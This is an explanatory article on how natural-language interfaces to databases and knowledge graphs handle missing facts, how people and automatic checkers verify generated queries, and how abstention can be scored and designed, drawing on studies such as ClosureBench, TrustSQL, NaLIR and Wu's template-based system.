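When a query finds no clinic in the South, a system that answers "No" relies on the closed-world assumption, which holds that whatever the data does not contain is false. *Handling Ontology Gaps in Semantic Parsing* (Bacciu, Damonte and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Raymond Reiter. If an airline's database has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, we can safely conclude that the flight doesn't connect the two cities, because an airline lists all its flights.

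The opposite, the open-world assumption, treats a missing fact as unknown. It suits a public graph such as Wikidata, where a person without recorded children may well have some. Many sources lie between the two because they are complete for some relations and incomplete for others. Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi (2026), in *ClosureBench*, define all three cases precisely. Let $P(e)$ be the fact in question, for instance that Fern is a clinic, and let $C$ be the set of relations for which the source is complete. Their rules then amount to

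$$
\text{answer} =
\begin{cases}
\text{true} & \text{if } P(e) \text{ is stored or follows from stored facts and rules} \\
\text{false} & \text{if not, and the source explicitly denies } P(e) \\
\text{false} & \text{if neither holds, and } P \in C \\
\text{unknown} & \text{if neither holds, and } P \notin C
\end{cases}
$$

This is the closed-world assumption if $C$ contains every relation, and the open-world assumption if $C$ is empty. The health authority presumably knows all its own sites but lacks some of their figures. Its table therefore supports answering "no" to whether there is a clinic in the South, but only "unknown" to whether Cedar had any visits.

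The engine receives no set $C$, so an empty result can have three meanings. If the table lists every site, the South has no clinic. If somebody hasn't yet entered two new southern sites, the answer is unknown. If the model wrote `region = 'south'` in lower case, the result is empty because the case doesn't match, whether or not the South has clinics. The output is the same in all three cases, so a system that turns it into "No" hides the difference. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the SQL systems returned nothing for a reference about the cancer drug alectinib, although the table contained it in a free-text description. The models that read the table made up references, and only the hybrids found the right one.

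When a question contains a negation, the same information stored in two ways can give different answers, even if each query looks right. Take the question "Which sites did not have more than 90 visits?" In SQL, comparing Cedar's empty cell with 90 gives neither true nor false, and `WHERE` keeps only the rows for which the condition is true, so `NOT (visits > 90)` returns Dale and Fern but not Cedar. In the graph, a natural SPARQL query selects sites that have no visits fact above 90. Cedar has no visits fact, so that query returns Dale, Fern and Cedar.

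A store can also lose a "none" that somebody recorded. *From Metadata to Meaning* (2026) describes building a knowledge graph from the records of a biodiversity research programme. Its forms let researchers select "none", for example if a publication studied no particular species. In the graph, that choice became a missing link, which looks the same as an unanswered question. The project ran out of time before finding a solution. The survey *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) argues that stores of this kind need explicit negative facts, so that "studied no species" would be a stored statement.

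A language model that reads evidence has to interpret missing facts itself. Belardinelli and colleagues tested this with 320 short scenarios, each in three versions that differ only in the stated assumption about missing facts. In one scenario, software may go live if it has passed its tests and has approval, and the record doesn't mention approval. The right answer is "unknown" if the record may be incomplete and "false" if it lists every approval. In 192 of the scenarios, the right answer changes with the assumption. Llama 4 Maverick answered all three versions correctly in 99% of these, Llama 4 Scout in 18%, and the other four models, from DeepSeek and Mistral, in 28% to 78%.

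Most of the errors were overly cautious. When the prompt declared only certain relations complete, including the one in question, models often answered "unknown" where the rules required "false", and DeepSeek V4 Pro got 38% of these cases wrong. Some models made the opposite error in a version with two sources. About 30% of the time, DeepSeek V4 Flash treated a claim's absence from the incomplete source as proof that it was false. The scenarios come from templates, so they are more uniform than real records, but the prompts stated which relations were complete, which real databases rarely do.

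### When the schema or the facts are missing

When the schema lacks a relation that a question needs, a system that writes queries can confidently answer a different question instead of returning an empty result, which would at least hint that something may be missing. Bacciu and colleagues trained a model to write queries but withheld the relation "cause of death", then asked whether Christopher Columbus died from Covid before 2020. The model used "date of death" instead, and the query ran. A check on the date alone would presumably return "yes". The model was small and is now old, but any system that has to express every question in the available relations can make the same kind of error. Such a system appears to have full coverage because it always returns something, even though some of its answers are wrong with no sign of the error.

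*GenSPARQL* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap that does lead to an empty result. Its graph of the 2026 football World Cup contains 1,248 players but no playing positions, so a query for the positions of the Argentine players returns nothing, even though every player has a position. GenSPARQL fills such gaps by having a language model supply the value while the query runs. The three small open models tested were right for 55% to 59% of the positions they supplied, compared with 33% for answering "midfielder" every time. For the birth years of Nobel laureates, the models were right 69% to 90% of the time.

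This raises coverage but weakens the main advantage of a query. The engine still selects the players, but their positions come from the model's memory and appear alongside stored facts in the results. The software guarantees that any name it matches to an entity refers to one in the graph, but not that the value is correct. Unless the display clearly marks generated values, readers may trust them as much as stored ones.

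Incomplete data also affects systems that read evidence. *MissDiag* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 systems the facts for each of 1,050 questions, then removed up to 30% of them. When facts next to the answer were removed, every system's F1 score fell by 10 to 21 points out of 100. Removing facts around the question's subject had much less effect and sometimes improved the score, probably because it removed distractions. The four language models that read the facts directly lost an average of 30 points on questions with several answers, compared with 14 on questions with one. These models were small, and the study didn't test generated queries, but a query would also miss any answer that depends on a deleted fact.

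Another approach is to predict the missing facts from patterns in the rest of the graph. El Khatib and Difallah (2026) do this in *Explore-over-Graph* and report better results on incomplete graphs than comparable methods with no special training for the task. The improvement held with several language models, and they conclude that stronger models alone do not make up for missing evidence. A predicted fact may be true, but the store doesn't contain it, so an answer based on it is only as reliable as the prediction.

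### One public store, two designs

Google tried both methods on Data Commons, a large collection of public statistics from census bureaus, the United Nations and other organisations. In *Knowing When to Ask*, Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues (2024) wrote 101 test questions for it, all but five of them about public statistics. The models are long out of date, but the study still shows how two accuracy figures from the same project can measure different things.

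In the first design, a model answers from memory and writes a short question beside each figure it gives. Software matches that question to one of a fixed set of templates, such as "How many XX in YY", and queries Data Commons. The stored figure then appears next to the model's own, so that the user can compare them. In the second design, a model turns the user's question into several simpler ones, Data Commons returns tables for them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro reads the tables and writes the answer. The input averaged 38,000 tokens. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested each design with two sizes of model:

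| What the evaluators checked | Smaller model | Larger model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stored figures shown beside the model's own | 57.7% right | 58.8% right |
| The model's own figures | 4.9% right | 16.7% right |
| Figures quoted from retrieved tables | 98.6% right | 98.9% right |
| Inferences drawn from those figures | 71.9% right | 76.4% right |

The 99% score for reading tables and the 58% score for running queries can't be compared directly, because evaluators judged the first against the retrieved table, which measures faithful copying, and the second against the user's question, which measures correctness. Suppose someone asks about the North and the system fetches the South's figures by mistake. If it reports the South's average, 145, the answer passes a check against the retrieved table but fails a check against the question. The figures from running queries would also score close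 to 100% if they were judged only against the store, because software put them in the answer unchanged.

Most of the wrong figures in the first design were real statistics about something else. Data Commons often lacked the exact statistic needed, and its interface returned a related one. Similarly, the model in Bacciu and colleagues' example gave the date of death instead of the cause.

When answers went beyond lookup, some of the inferences were false, such as a top five that left out a country. Others had no support in the data, as when a model concluded from a median age of 35 that a place had many young professionals and families. Questions of judgement also depend on inferences that go beyond the data. A query can rank the health authority's sites by visits, but no row contains the priorities that would determine which one should close. A model can write a recommendation anyway, and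 the accurate figures in it may make the rest look better supported than it is.

Coverage was low in both designs. For the first, Radhakrishnan and colleagues state that 23% to 24% of the model's questions got a response, but their counts suggest higher rates, with 366 figures for the smaller model's 793 questions (46%) and 114 for the larger model's 407 (28%). In the second design, only 24 or 29 of the 101 answers contained figures from Data Commons, depending on the model.

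The reported causes of unanswered questions are much the same for both designs. Data Commons often had no suitable dataset, which accounts for about 40% of the unanswered questions in the second design. It had over 180,000 statistical variables for the United States but far fewer for other countries. In another 31% to 40% of cases, the model wrote incomplete or wrong questions for Data Commons. In about one case in ten, Gemini received the right tables but didn't use them. Without any tables, though, Gemini gave figures in only 9% of its answers, and 39% of those figures were right.

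Language models can now use the same data through a more flexible interface. *Introducing the Data Commons Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server* (Shah, 2025) announces a standard connection that lets AI agents, models that carry out several steps on their own, search Data Commons and fetch figures. *Access public data insights faster* (Moscoe, 2026) announces a version that Google hosts, so users no longer need to run the software themselves. The examples include rankings, comparisons and correlations, such as the one between unemployment and obesity across US states. Neither announcement gives accuracy or coverage figures.

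An agent can also check what data exists before it tries to answer, by sending a question such as "What health data do you have for Africa?" This could prevent some of the 2024 failures, in which models wrote questions without knowing what the store contained. If the dataset is missing, the agent can only report that, but there is a risk that it will use the nearest substitute instead.

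## What a person can check

A user can spot a substituted statistic only if the system shows what it looked up along with the figure. A query-based system can show the query, a restatement of it in plain language, the results of intermediate steps, and the rows used in the answer. A system that answers from retrieved evidence can show the rows or passages the model received, usually as citations. These records expose different mistakes, and some are much easier to read than others.

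### What each record exposes

| What a person can inspect | What it can reveal | What it hides | Skill needed | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The query | Missing filter, wrong column, wrong calculation | Wrong or missing data | Reading SQL, knowing the schema | Seconds if short, many minutes if complex |
| A restatement in words | The same, if the restatement is accurate | Its own mistakes, wrong or missing data | Careful reading | About a minute |
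| Intermediate results | A step that returns nothing or repeats rows | Records that nobody entered | A sense of what each step should return | A minute or more |
| The rows used | Rows that don't belong, odd figures | Rows left out | Knowing the data | Seconds for ten rows, impractical for thousands |
| Passages and citations | A miscopied figure, a claim without support | Evidence the system never fetched | Careful reading | Seconds for a short passage |

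The times are rough and vary a lot with the question. For example, three wrong averages for the North each need a different check. A query without the region filter returns 118. Anyone who reads SQL can see that the `WHERE` line is missing, and a list of the rows used would include Elm and Fern, which are in the South. A query that counts Cedar's empty cell as zero returns 75. The list of rows looks fine because all four sites are in the North, so the mistake is visible only in the query or in an intermediate table with a 0 beside Cedar. The third average, 120, came from the retrieval system that kept two rows. Both rows are accurate, so only someone who knows that the North has more sites would notice the mistake.

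*ScenarioBench* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) reports the same kind of omission in 16 invented cases about marketing rules, such as Canada's anti-spam law. The system had to reach a decision and cite the clauses that justified it. Every decision was correct and every citation was supported, but the citations covered only 54% of the clauses needed for a complete justification. The test is tiny and artificial, but anyone who checks only the clauses a system cites will miss omissions like these.

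### Readable passages and unreadable queries

The main objection to relying on queries is that few people can read them well enough to check them. Most people can compare a sentence with the row it cites, but not many can tell whether a nested query with three joins answers their question. In *Explaining Queries over Web Tables to Non-Experts*, Berant, Deutch and colleagues (2018) found that people without training failed to pick out the right query when they saw only the formal version. The queries were in lambda DCS, a terse research language in which `R[Year].City.Athens` means the years of all rows whose city is Athens, so SQL might have been somewhat easier.

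Readable evidence helps only if it contains the answer, though. One row is easier to check than any query about Alder's visits, but the three-line query is the only practical thing to check for an average over four million rows. Li and Jagadish (2014), in *Constructing an Interactive Natural Language Interface for Relational Databases*, contrast this with web search, where people can judge a result by reading it. If a database returns "5" as someone's average number of publications per year, people can't tell from the number alone whether it is right.

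People who know SQL can also miss errors in a generated query. Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, gave 20 people who knew SQL the same 12 questions from BIRD. Ten wrote their own queries, and the other ten used a commercial system in which GPT-4o wrote a query that they could read and edit. The GPT-4o group took 31% less time per question but answered 46% correctly, compared with 64% for the group that wrote its own SQL. With groups this small, the gap could be chance (p = 0.08), and it shrinks to 14 points if one session in which the system kept timing out is excluded. Most of the wrong answers came from queries that ran without any sign of a problem. The tasks also included hints that named the columns and operations to use, so checking should have been easier than in ordinary work.

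Complex queries can take a long time to repair, even with help. In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked 16 people, half of them beginners, to repair faulty queries that would be difficult even for database experts, in up to 20 minutes each. With only a search engine, participants finished 5 of 16 tasks. When they could also use ChatGPT, running GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, they finished 32 of 43, though a finished repair could still be wrong. Each person had three tasks with the chatbot and only one without, so Sullivan and colleagues treat the comparison as exploratory. Nearly three quarters of the prompts asked for help with understanding the query or with a limited step, and some participants deliberately withheld context to keep the model from taking over the repair. Others looked at the model's repair before working out their own, so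 they had to judge it without having diagnosed the problem.

### Putting the query back into words

One remedy is to translate the query back into ordinary language. Berant and colleagues wrote software that does this with fixed grammar rules, for questions about Wikipedia tables. For a question about the last Olympics in Greece, it produces "maximum value in column Year where Country is Greece".

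A restatement can expose a query that returns the right answer by accident. In one example, the question is in which year a football team last played in the USL A-League. One candidate query takes the latest year listed for that league, while another takes the earliest year among the rows with the highest value in the column for a cup competition. Both return 2004, but a reader can tell them apart by their restatements.

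The software also highlights table cells at three levels: cells that make up the result, cells the query examined to get it, and the remaining cells in the columns it drew values from. The second level distinguishes the right query from the one that filters for clinics instead of the North. Both average the same three figures, so a list of source rows looks identical, but the wrong query's highlights would mark cells in the `kind` column instead of `region`. For a large table, the software displays only a few sample rows, which help a person understand the query but not check the data.

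To test the explanations, Berant and colleagues recruited 35 crowd workers and gave each 20 questions with seven candidate queries per question. The workers had to mark the correct query or reject all seven, and they were right 78.4% of the time.

| Who chose the query | Right query |
| --- | --- |
| The system alone | 37.1% |
| The worker | 44.6% |
| The worker, or the system if the worker rejected all seven | 48.7% |
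| Best possible choice among the seven | 56.0% |

The last row is an upper limit, because the system produced no correct candidate in the other 44% of cases. The worker should have rejected every candidate in those 308 cases, but the published counts imply that the worker approved a wrong query in about 70 of them, or 23%.

Highlighting saved time but didn't change accuracy. In a separate comparison with ten workers per group, those who had only restatements took 24.7 minutes on average for 20 questions. Those who also had highlights took 16.2 minutes, or about 49 seconds per question to compare seven candidates.

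### Confirming the question first

NaLIR, Li and Jagadish's system, lets the user confirm an interpretation of the question as well as see the result. For example, a user might ask for authors who have more papers than Bob in VLDB after 2000. VLDB is both a conference and a journal, so NaLIR shows the two options and the user picks one. Next, it lists up to five ways to read the sentence's structure. Finally, it shows anything it has added. In this case, it assumes that the limits on venue and year also apply to Bob's papers, and the user can remove that assumption.

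Li and Jagadish tested NaLIR with 14 people who knew little or nothing about query languages. They described the tasks in Chinese and had participants write the questions in English, so that nobody could copy the wording of the task. Each person used NaLIR with the confirmation steps, NaLIR without them, and an academic search website that covered the same data.

| Tasks solved | NaLIR with confirmation | NaLIR without | Website |
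| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | 34 of 34 | 26 of 32 | 20 of 33 |
| Medium | 34 of 34 | 23 of 34 | 18 of 32 |
| Hard | 20 of 30 | 15 of 32 | 18 of 33 |

Without confirmation, 34 tasks failed according to the paper's table (32 according to its text), and participants noticed only seven of the failures, five of them because the result was empty. Most of the wrong answers they accepted were totals. With confirmation, ten tasks failed and participants accepted four wrong answers. Li and Jagadish attribute those four to ambiguous wording in NaLIR's explanations.

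Confirmation raised the average time for a solved task from 34 to 48 seconds on simple tasks and from 51 to 103 seconds on hard ones. On hard tasks, the five interpretations offered sometimes didn't include the right one, much as Berant and colleagues' seven queries often didn't include the right query. NaLIR predates large language models and misread sentences that a current model would understand. But current models still choose between interpretations without telling the user, as Xu and colleagues found with SpecBridge, and a confirmation step is designed to show users those choices.

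### Finding an error and fixing it

Explanations were less effective in a study that used harder errors. Ning, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors*, collected wrong queries that three translation models had written for Spider, an older benchmark, and had 26 people repair them. Nine had little or no SQL experience. For each query, software randomly assigned participants to edit unaided or with one of three aids.

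| Aid | Repaired correctly | Average time for a correct repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None, editing the SQL directly | 55% | 110 seconds |
| Step-by-step explanation with intermediate results | 56% | 111 seconds |
| Diagram of the query | 60% | 116 seconds |
| Chatbot that asks about doubtful parts | 53% | 129 seconds |

None of the differences was statistically significant, but 13 of the 26 participants ranked the step-by-step explanation as the most useful option, and 16 ranked the chatbot as the least useful. Novices used the step-by-step explanation for 86% of the queries where it was available, and experienced users for 53%. One experienced participant called the explanation redundant because most errors were visible at first glance.

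The result is weaker evidence against explanations than it looks. Every query in the study was wrong, so the study couldn't test whether an aid helps people tell wrong queries from right ones. Ning and colleagues also counted a task as plain editing whenever the participant ignored the aid, which undid some of the random assignment. Most participants said the step-by-step explanation helped them find the faulty part of the query, but half said it didn't help them repair that part. One participant realised something was wrong when they saw an empty intermediate result. A user who only needs to decide whether to believe an answer can stop once they find an error.

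Combining several aids may also work better than offering one. Ipeirotis and Zheng describe a study of SQLucid, which combines written explanations with highlighting and direct editing. The study's 30 participants completed 85% of tasks correctly with SQLucid, compared with 67% with a step-by-step system and 56% with a chatbot.

### When a model writes the explanation

Berant and colleagues used fixed rules to generate their restatements, so each one should match the query even when the query doesn't match the question. Language models write more natural explanations, but these are less certain to be accurate. *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (Pusch, Courtiol and Conrad, 2026) describes a system in which the same model writes a Cypher query, explains it and revises it when the user objects.

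The paper's opening example shows how an explanation of the query can help. A user asks who wrote graphclust, and the query returns nothing. The explanation shows that the query searched for a publication called graphclust. The user replies that graphclust is a software package, and the revised query finds its author. Without the explanation, the user might have mistaken the empty result for a gap in the data.

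To test how well models explain queries, Pusch and colleagues wrote 90 Cypher queries for an invented graph about films, 75 with faults and 15 without. They asked five models to explain each query, summarize it in one sentence and point out any faults.

| Model | Summary right and complete | Faults flagged | False alarms on sound queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-preview | 77% | 88% | 1 of 15 |
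| DeepSeek reasoner | 73% | 89% | 0 of 15 |
| o3-mini | 71% | 77% | 0 of 15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 67% | 68% | 7 of 15 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52% | 85% | 5 of 15 |

The models' most common error was leaving a year out of the summary, which accounts for more than four in five of the DeepSeek reasoner's wrong summaries. This omission hides one of the query's filters from the user. Suppose someone asks for all of an actor's films and the query wrongly keeps only those released after 2000. A summary without the year matches the question exactly, so the user approves a wrong query. The full step-by-step explanation sometimes included the year, but a busy user may read only the summary.

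These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones probably do better. But many of the faults were easy to spot, such as a relation in which an actor "eats" a film, and the models were prompted to look for reversed relations and strange names. The models also judged each query without a user's question to compare it with. A query that averages visits across all sites is sensible by itself but wrong if the question was about the North. In the graphclust example, the query passed the model's plausibility check, and the user saw the mistake.

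People can also make mistakes when they check an answer against the explanation that came with it. *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023) describes how 22 employees of a large software company checked analyses written by OpenAI's Code Interpreter. They had the code, a written explanation, and the original, intermediate and final tables. In 41 of 52 checks, the analyst began with the AI's procedure and typically turned to the data after something looked wrong. In one task, the AI had to find how many of their November purchases customers had returned, but it added up quantities instead of counting distinct products. An analyst worked out from the AI's explanation and code what the result should look like, then approved the result because it matched.

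The analysts could check answers more independently by using the data and their background knowledge. One looked through the table and found that the AI had overlooked products under the brand name "Nivea Men" when listing the five top-rated Nivea products. Another rejected a list of Bollywood films because it included *Jurassic World*. Neither needed to read code. All participants had just completed a practice task containing a deliberate error, so they were probably more alert than usual.

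Sometimes the data is hard to get at. Hugie, Irger and colleagues (2026), in *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, observed ten biologists who used an AI agent, Claude Science, to analyse their own tissue images. All ten inspected images to check its work. None of the 75 charts and pictures it produced was interactive, and four of the biologists opened their data or results in a separate viewer. One of them did not get a working view until 24 minutes after the first attempt failed. For a database, the equivalent viewer is a table of source rows that the user can sort and filter.

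### Automatic checkers

Software can also check a query before anyone sees the answer. Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, tested three ways of doing this, all with the model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The simplest gives a model the question, the query and the schema, and asks whether the query is right. Another, a round-trip check, has one model translate the SQL back into a question without seeing the original. A second model then rates how well the two questions match from 1 to 5, and the query passes if the rating is 4 or more.

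The third method resembles a test a programmer might write. A model generates a small database and works out the answer without running the query. The checker then runs the query on that database and compares the results. For the question about the North, the table might contain two northern sites with 10 and 30 visits and a southern one with 80, so the expected average is 20. A query without the region filter returns 40 and fails. The clinic query would also fail if the southern site is a clinic.

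| Checker | Wrong queries it accepts | Right queries it rejects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct question to a model | 78% | 6% |
| Round trip | 66% | 16% |
| Invented database | 60% | 17% |
| All three must accept | 36% | 33% |

Even the strictest combination lets through more than a third of the wrong queries, and it rejects a third of the right ones. It does catch more than any single checker, because the methods tend to miss different errors. If the round trip and the invented database failed independently, both would accept a wrong query with probability

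$$0.658 \times 0.595 \approx 0.39$$

The measured figure is 0.40. If all three were independent, their combined figure would be 0.30, but it is 0.36 when measured, so the direct question adds less than you would expect from its own score.

Some of the apparent mistakes come from faulty reference queries in the benchmarks. Alrashed and colleagues examined 90 reference queries that the invented-database check had rejected, and found that 63 were wrong or belonged to an ambiguous question. After correcting for this, they estimate that the check rejects about 4% of correct queries, far fewer than the table suggests, and accepts about 41% of wrong ones.

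Before any checking, 27% of the generated queries were wrong by the benchmarks' standard. Among those that all three checkers accepted, 17% were still wrong, so labelling an answer "verified" would overstate its reliability. In a small sample, the wrong queries that got through typically returned the wrong columns or had a loosened condition, such as an "or" in place of an "and". The checkers use the question, the query and a description of the schema with some example values, but not the full stored data, so they would miss a mistyped figure for Birch or a site that nobody entered. Of the three checks, the direct question takes about 8 seconds, the round trip 41 and the invented database 51. Running the last two takes over 90 seconds in total, close to the time that people in Ning and colleagues' study needed to repair a query.

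### Trusting right answers more, or all answers more

Showing people evidence is useful if it makes them accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Researchers call trust calibrated when it follows reliability in this way. Let $p$ be the share of a system's answers that are right, and let $a_R$ and $a_W$ be the shares of right and wrong answers that people accept. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

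$$\frac{p\,a_R}{p\,a_R + (1-p)\,a_W}$$

Suppose that 80 of 100 answers are right, and people accept half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones. They then accept 40 right answers and 10 wrong ones. If a new display leads them to accept 90% of each, they accept 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones. Trust has risen, but the share of accepted answers that are right is still 80%, and people now act on eight more wrong answers. To improve that share, a display has to raise the acceptance rate for right answers, $a_R$, by a larger factor than the rate for wrong answers, $a_W$.

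Most of the evidence suggests that citations make people trust all answers more. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, even random links raised trust unless people checked them. Hugie and colleagues cite a study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations also made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, whether or not these were correct. They also cite Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that explanations can reduce undue reliance when checking is worth the effort. A short restatement is easier to check than a long query, so checking it is more likely to be worth the effort.

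The evidence on queries is more encouraging but indirect. NaLIR's users noticed 7 of 34 failures without the confirmation steps and avoided accepting 6 of 10 with them. The numbers are small, and the steps also changed which errors were left to notice. In Ipeirotis and Zheng's study, people's positive remarks while working didn't reliably predict a right answer, whether they wrote the SQL themselves or checked GPT-4o's. Average confidence was 6.4 out of 7 with SQLucid, compared with 5.3 and 3.8 with the other two systems. Accuracy was higher too, but we can't tell from the averages whether people were more confident about the answers that were right. None of these studies ran the much more direct test of giving people the same mix of right and wrong answers, some with queries and others with citations, and comparing how often they accepted each kind.

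Asking people to do something with the evidence may work better than showing it to them. NaLIR's users had to choose between interpretations, which is hard to do without thinking about the question. Hugie and colleagues cite research by Buçinca and colleagues in which designs that prompted more deliberate thought reduced overreliance, but participants rated the most effective designs lowest. A company that picks its interface by user satisfaction could therefore end up with one that makes wrong answers easier to accept.

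Prior beliefs also affect which answers people accept. In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, also described by Hugie and colleagues, 28 pathology experts gave more weight to an AI's inaccurate estimates when these agreed with the experts' own earlier errors. A manager who believes that the North has only two sites would probably be convinced by an average of 120 with accurate citations for Alder and Birch.

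## When the system should decline to answer

That manager would be better off with no answer than with an average of 120. When a system declines to answer, which researchers call abstention, people can see that the answer is missing and look for it another way, whereas they might not notice a wrong answer. But a system that declines too readily is useless, so its designers have to decide how many right answers to give up to avoid one wrong answer.

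### What a wrong answer costs

Average accuracy doesn't help a user decide whether to trust a particular answer. If a system is right 85% of the time and presents every answer in the same way, the user can't tell which answers are wrong. They can check every answer, which removes most of the benefit of using the system, or accept a wrong one about one time in seven.

Lee, Chay and colleagues (2024), in *TrustSQL*, proposed a score that puts a price on wrong answers. For a question $x$ and a penalty $c$, it is

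$$
\phi_c(x) =
\begin{cases}
1 & \text{for a right answer, or for declining an unanswerable question} \\
0 & \text{for declining an answerable question} \\
-c & \text{for a wrong answer, or for any answer to an unanswerable question}
\end{cases}
$$

A system's overall score is the average over all questions. The penalty sets how many right answers it takes to make up for one wrong one. Take two systems and 100 answerable questions:

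| System | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score at c = 0 | At c = 1 | At c = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 85 | 15 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.70 | −0.65 |
| B | 60 | 2 | 38 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.40 |

The two systems tie when $0.85 - 0.15c = 0.60 - 0.02c$, or at a penalty of about 1.9. System B is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about twice as much harm as a right answer does good. That is probably true when the answer could lead to a clinic being closed, but probably not when the user is just curious.

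The same score also implies a rule for single questions. If an answer to an answerable question has probability $p$ of being right, returning it earns $p - c(1-p)$ on average, which is more than declining earns only if

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With a penalty of 1, the system should answer whenever it has a better than even chance of being right. With a penalty of 10, it needs a chance of at least 91%. Following this rule requires a good estimate of $p$ for each answer. System B's estimates can't be very good, because a perfect judge could cut A's 15 wrong answers to 2 by declining 13 questions, whereas B declines 38. If B is otherwise the same as A, it gives up 25 right answers.

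Half of TrustSQL's test questions are unanswerable. One asks for the average attendance capacity of all shows in a database that records attendance but not capacity. A model averaged the attendance column instead, and the query returned 1326.4. Declining an unanswerable question earns one point, so a system that declines every question scores 0.50. Lee and colleagues tested 14 systems on four datasets, and with a penalty of 10 for each wrong answer, only two of the 56 scores were above 0.50.

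Both winning scores came from systems that declined too many questions to be useful. One system scored 0.514 on questions about flights. The published figures imply that, of the 476 answerable questions, it got 43 right and 3 wrong and declined the other 430. The other system answered a single question correctly and declined the rest. These systems used long-obsolete models such as GPT-3.5, but a single score can hide the same behaviour in a newer system. Separate results for answerable and unanswerable questions would reveal it.

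### Declining by design

*Never the Number* (Wu, 2026) distinguishes two ways of declining to answer. In statistical abstention, the system produces a candidate answer and estimates whether that answer is right. In structural abstention, the system accepts only questions that match an approved form. It needs no estimate because it cannot turn any other question into a query.

*Towards a Theory of Natural Language Interfaces to Databases* (Popescu, Etzioni and Kautz, 2003) defines a class of "semantically tractable" questions and presents a system, Precise, that answers only those. Every word in the question, apart from fillers such as "the", must belong to a term that Precise can pair with a single table, column or stored value, and the pairings must fit together. In "What are the HP jobs on a Unix system?", HP could be a company or a computing platform, but Unix can only be a platform. The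 question needs only one platform, so HP must be the company. If two readings remain and lead to different queries, Precise asks the user to choose. If it doesn't recognise a word, it asks for a paraphrase.

Popescu and colleagues proved that Precise finds every valid reading of a tractable question and no invalid ones. In tests on several hundred questions about three databases, 97% of the restaurant questions, 88% of the job questions and 77.5% of the geography questions were tractable, and Precise made no mistakes on them. However, the proof assumes that the system's dictionary and grammatical parser are correct. If the dictionary linked a word to the wrong column, Precise would give a wrong answer without any warning.

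With a language model, users of this kind of system no longer have to phrase a question exactly as expected. Wu's rule for using language models safely is that a component that can fabricate may influence which question the system answers, but never which value it returns. A model may work out what the user wants and ask for missing details. Ordinary code then looks for a match among a few thousand question templates, each with a query written in advance. Once the user has confirmed the restated question, the code fills in the query and runs it. If no template matches, the system suggests the nearest questions it can answer.

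In one example, a sales manager asks for sales in two classes of store, but some stores belong to both. Adding the two totals would count those stores twice. A model writing SQL would probably return a plausible number based on one interpretation of the question. Wu's system has no template for the combination, so it prompts the manager to ask about one class at a time.

Wu lists four guarantees:

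- No language model produces a returned figure.
- Anyone can reconstruct the query from the confirmed question, because the same question always leads to the same query.
- When the system fails, it fails by visibly declining.
- The user has read the question before seeing its answer.

Wu also warns that, under this design, users may confirm a question carelessly, the author of a template may have attached the wrong query, and the templates may cover only a small share of what people ask. The faulty template is an exception to the third guarantee. If the template for regional averages lacked its region filter, everyone who asked about the North would get 118 with no sign of a problem. A reviewer can find that mistake once and fix it for everyone, which is an advantage over generated queries.

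Wu led the team that developed such a system at Apple, where it ran for about two years and answered sales staff's questions about products, stock and stores. The paper deliberately leaves out all figures on accuracy, speed and use, so the deployment shows that the design is workable but not how well it worked. The team never recorded how often the system answered, asked for details or declined. No one has tested Wu's main claim, that users notice more of the errors in a system of this kind.

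The company later moved to an agent that looks up names with tools and writes its own SQL. Wu sees this as support for the design, since the database still does the arithmetic and the agent leaves a record of its steps. But the agent can still return a wrong value if it chooses the wrong column or filter. Wu's comparison lists the agent's typical failure as a fluent wrong answer, which the rule was supposed to prevent. The company seems to have accepted that risk so it could answer more questions.

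*Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (Ai, 2026) describes a newer design meant to cover more questions without letting the model write SQL. Experts first write down what the data means, including every permitted connection between tables. In an insurance database, for example, the same person can be linked to a policy as its holder or as the agent who sold it. For each question, code lists the measures and connections that might apply, and the model chooses among them. The code then builds the query, including the filter that distinguishes holders from agents. The system declines to answer if the choices don't fit together or if the code can't calculate the total safely.

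Ai ran 38 questions about insurance three times each. The system got 37 right on every run and declined once on the remaining question, so it never returned a wrong answer. A model that wrote SQL directly got 21 right on every run, and 29 of its 114 runs returned a wrong result. However, that model didn't have the experts' definitions, and Ai developed the code while looking at the benchmark. The comparison also leaves out six other questions. The system can still choose a permitted connection that the user didn't mean.

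### Agreement among samples

Statistical abstention leaves the model free to write any query, so the system has to work out afterwards which answers to trust. A common method is to ask several times and see whether the answers agree:

1. The model writes, say, 50 queries for the same question, with some randomness so that they can differ.
2. The database runs them all.
3. Software groups the queries that return the same result.
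4. The system takes the result of the largest group as its answer, and that group's share of the queries as its confidence.

If 41 of the 50 queries return 100 for the North, six return 118 and three return 75, the answer is 100 with a confidence of 0.82, the share of queries that returned it. The method works to the extent that the model's mistakes differ from one query to the next. If the model misreads a question the same way every time, the confidence is 1 even if the answer is wrong.

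Requiring full agreement among samples can make a system decline many questions it would have answered correctly. In TrustSQL's test on flights, GPT-3.5 got 388 of the 476 answerable questions right and 88 wrong when it had to answer them all. When it answered only if five samples agreed, it got 164 right and 14 wrong.

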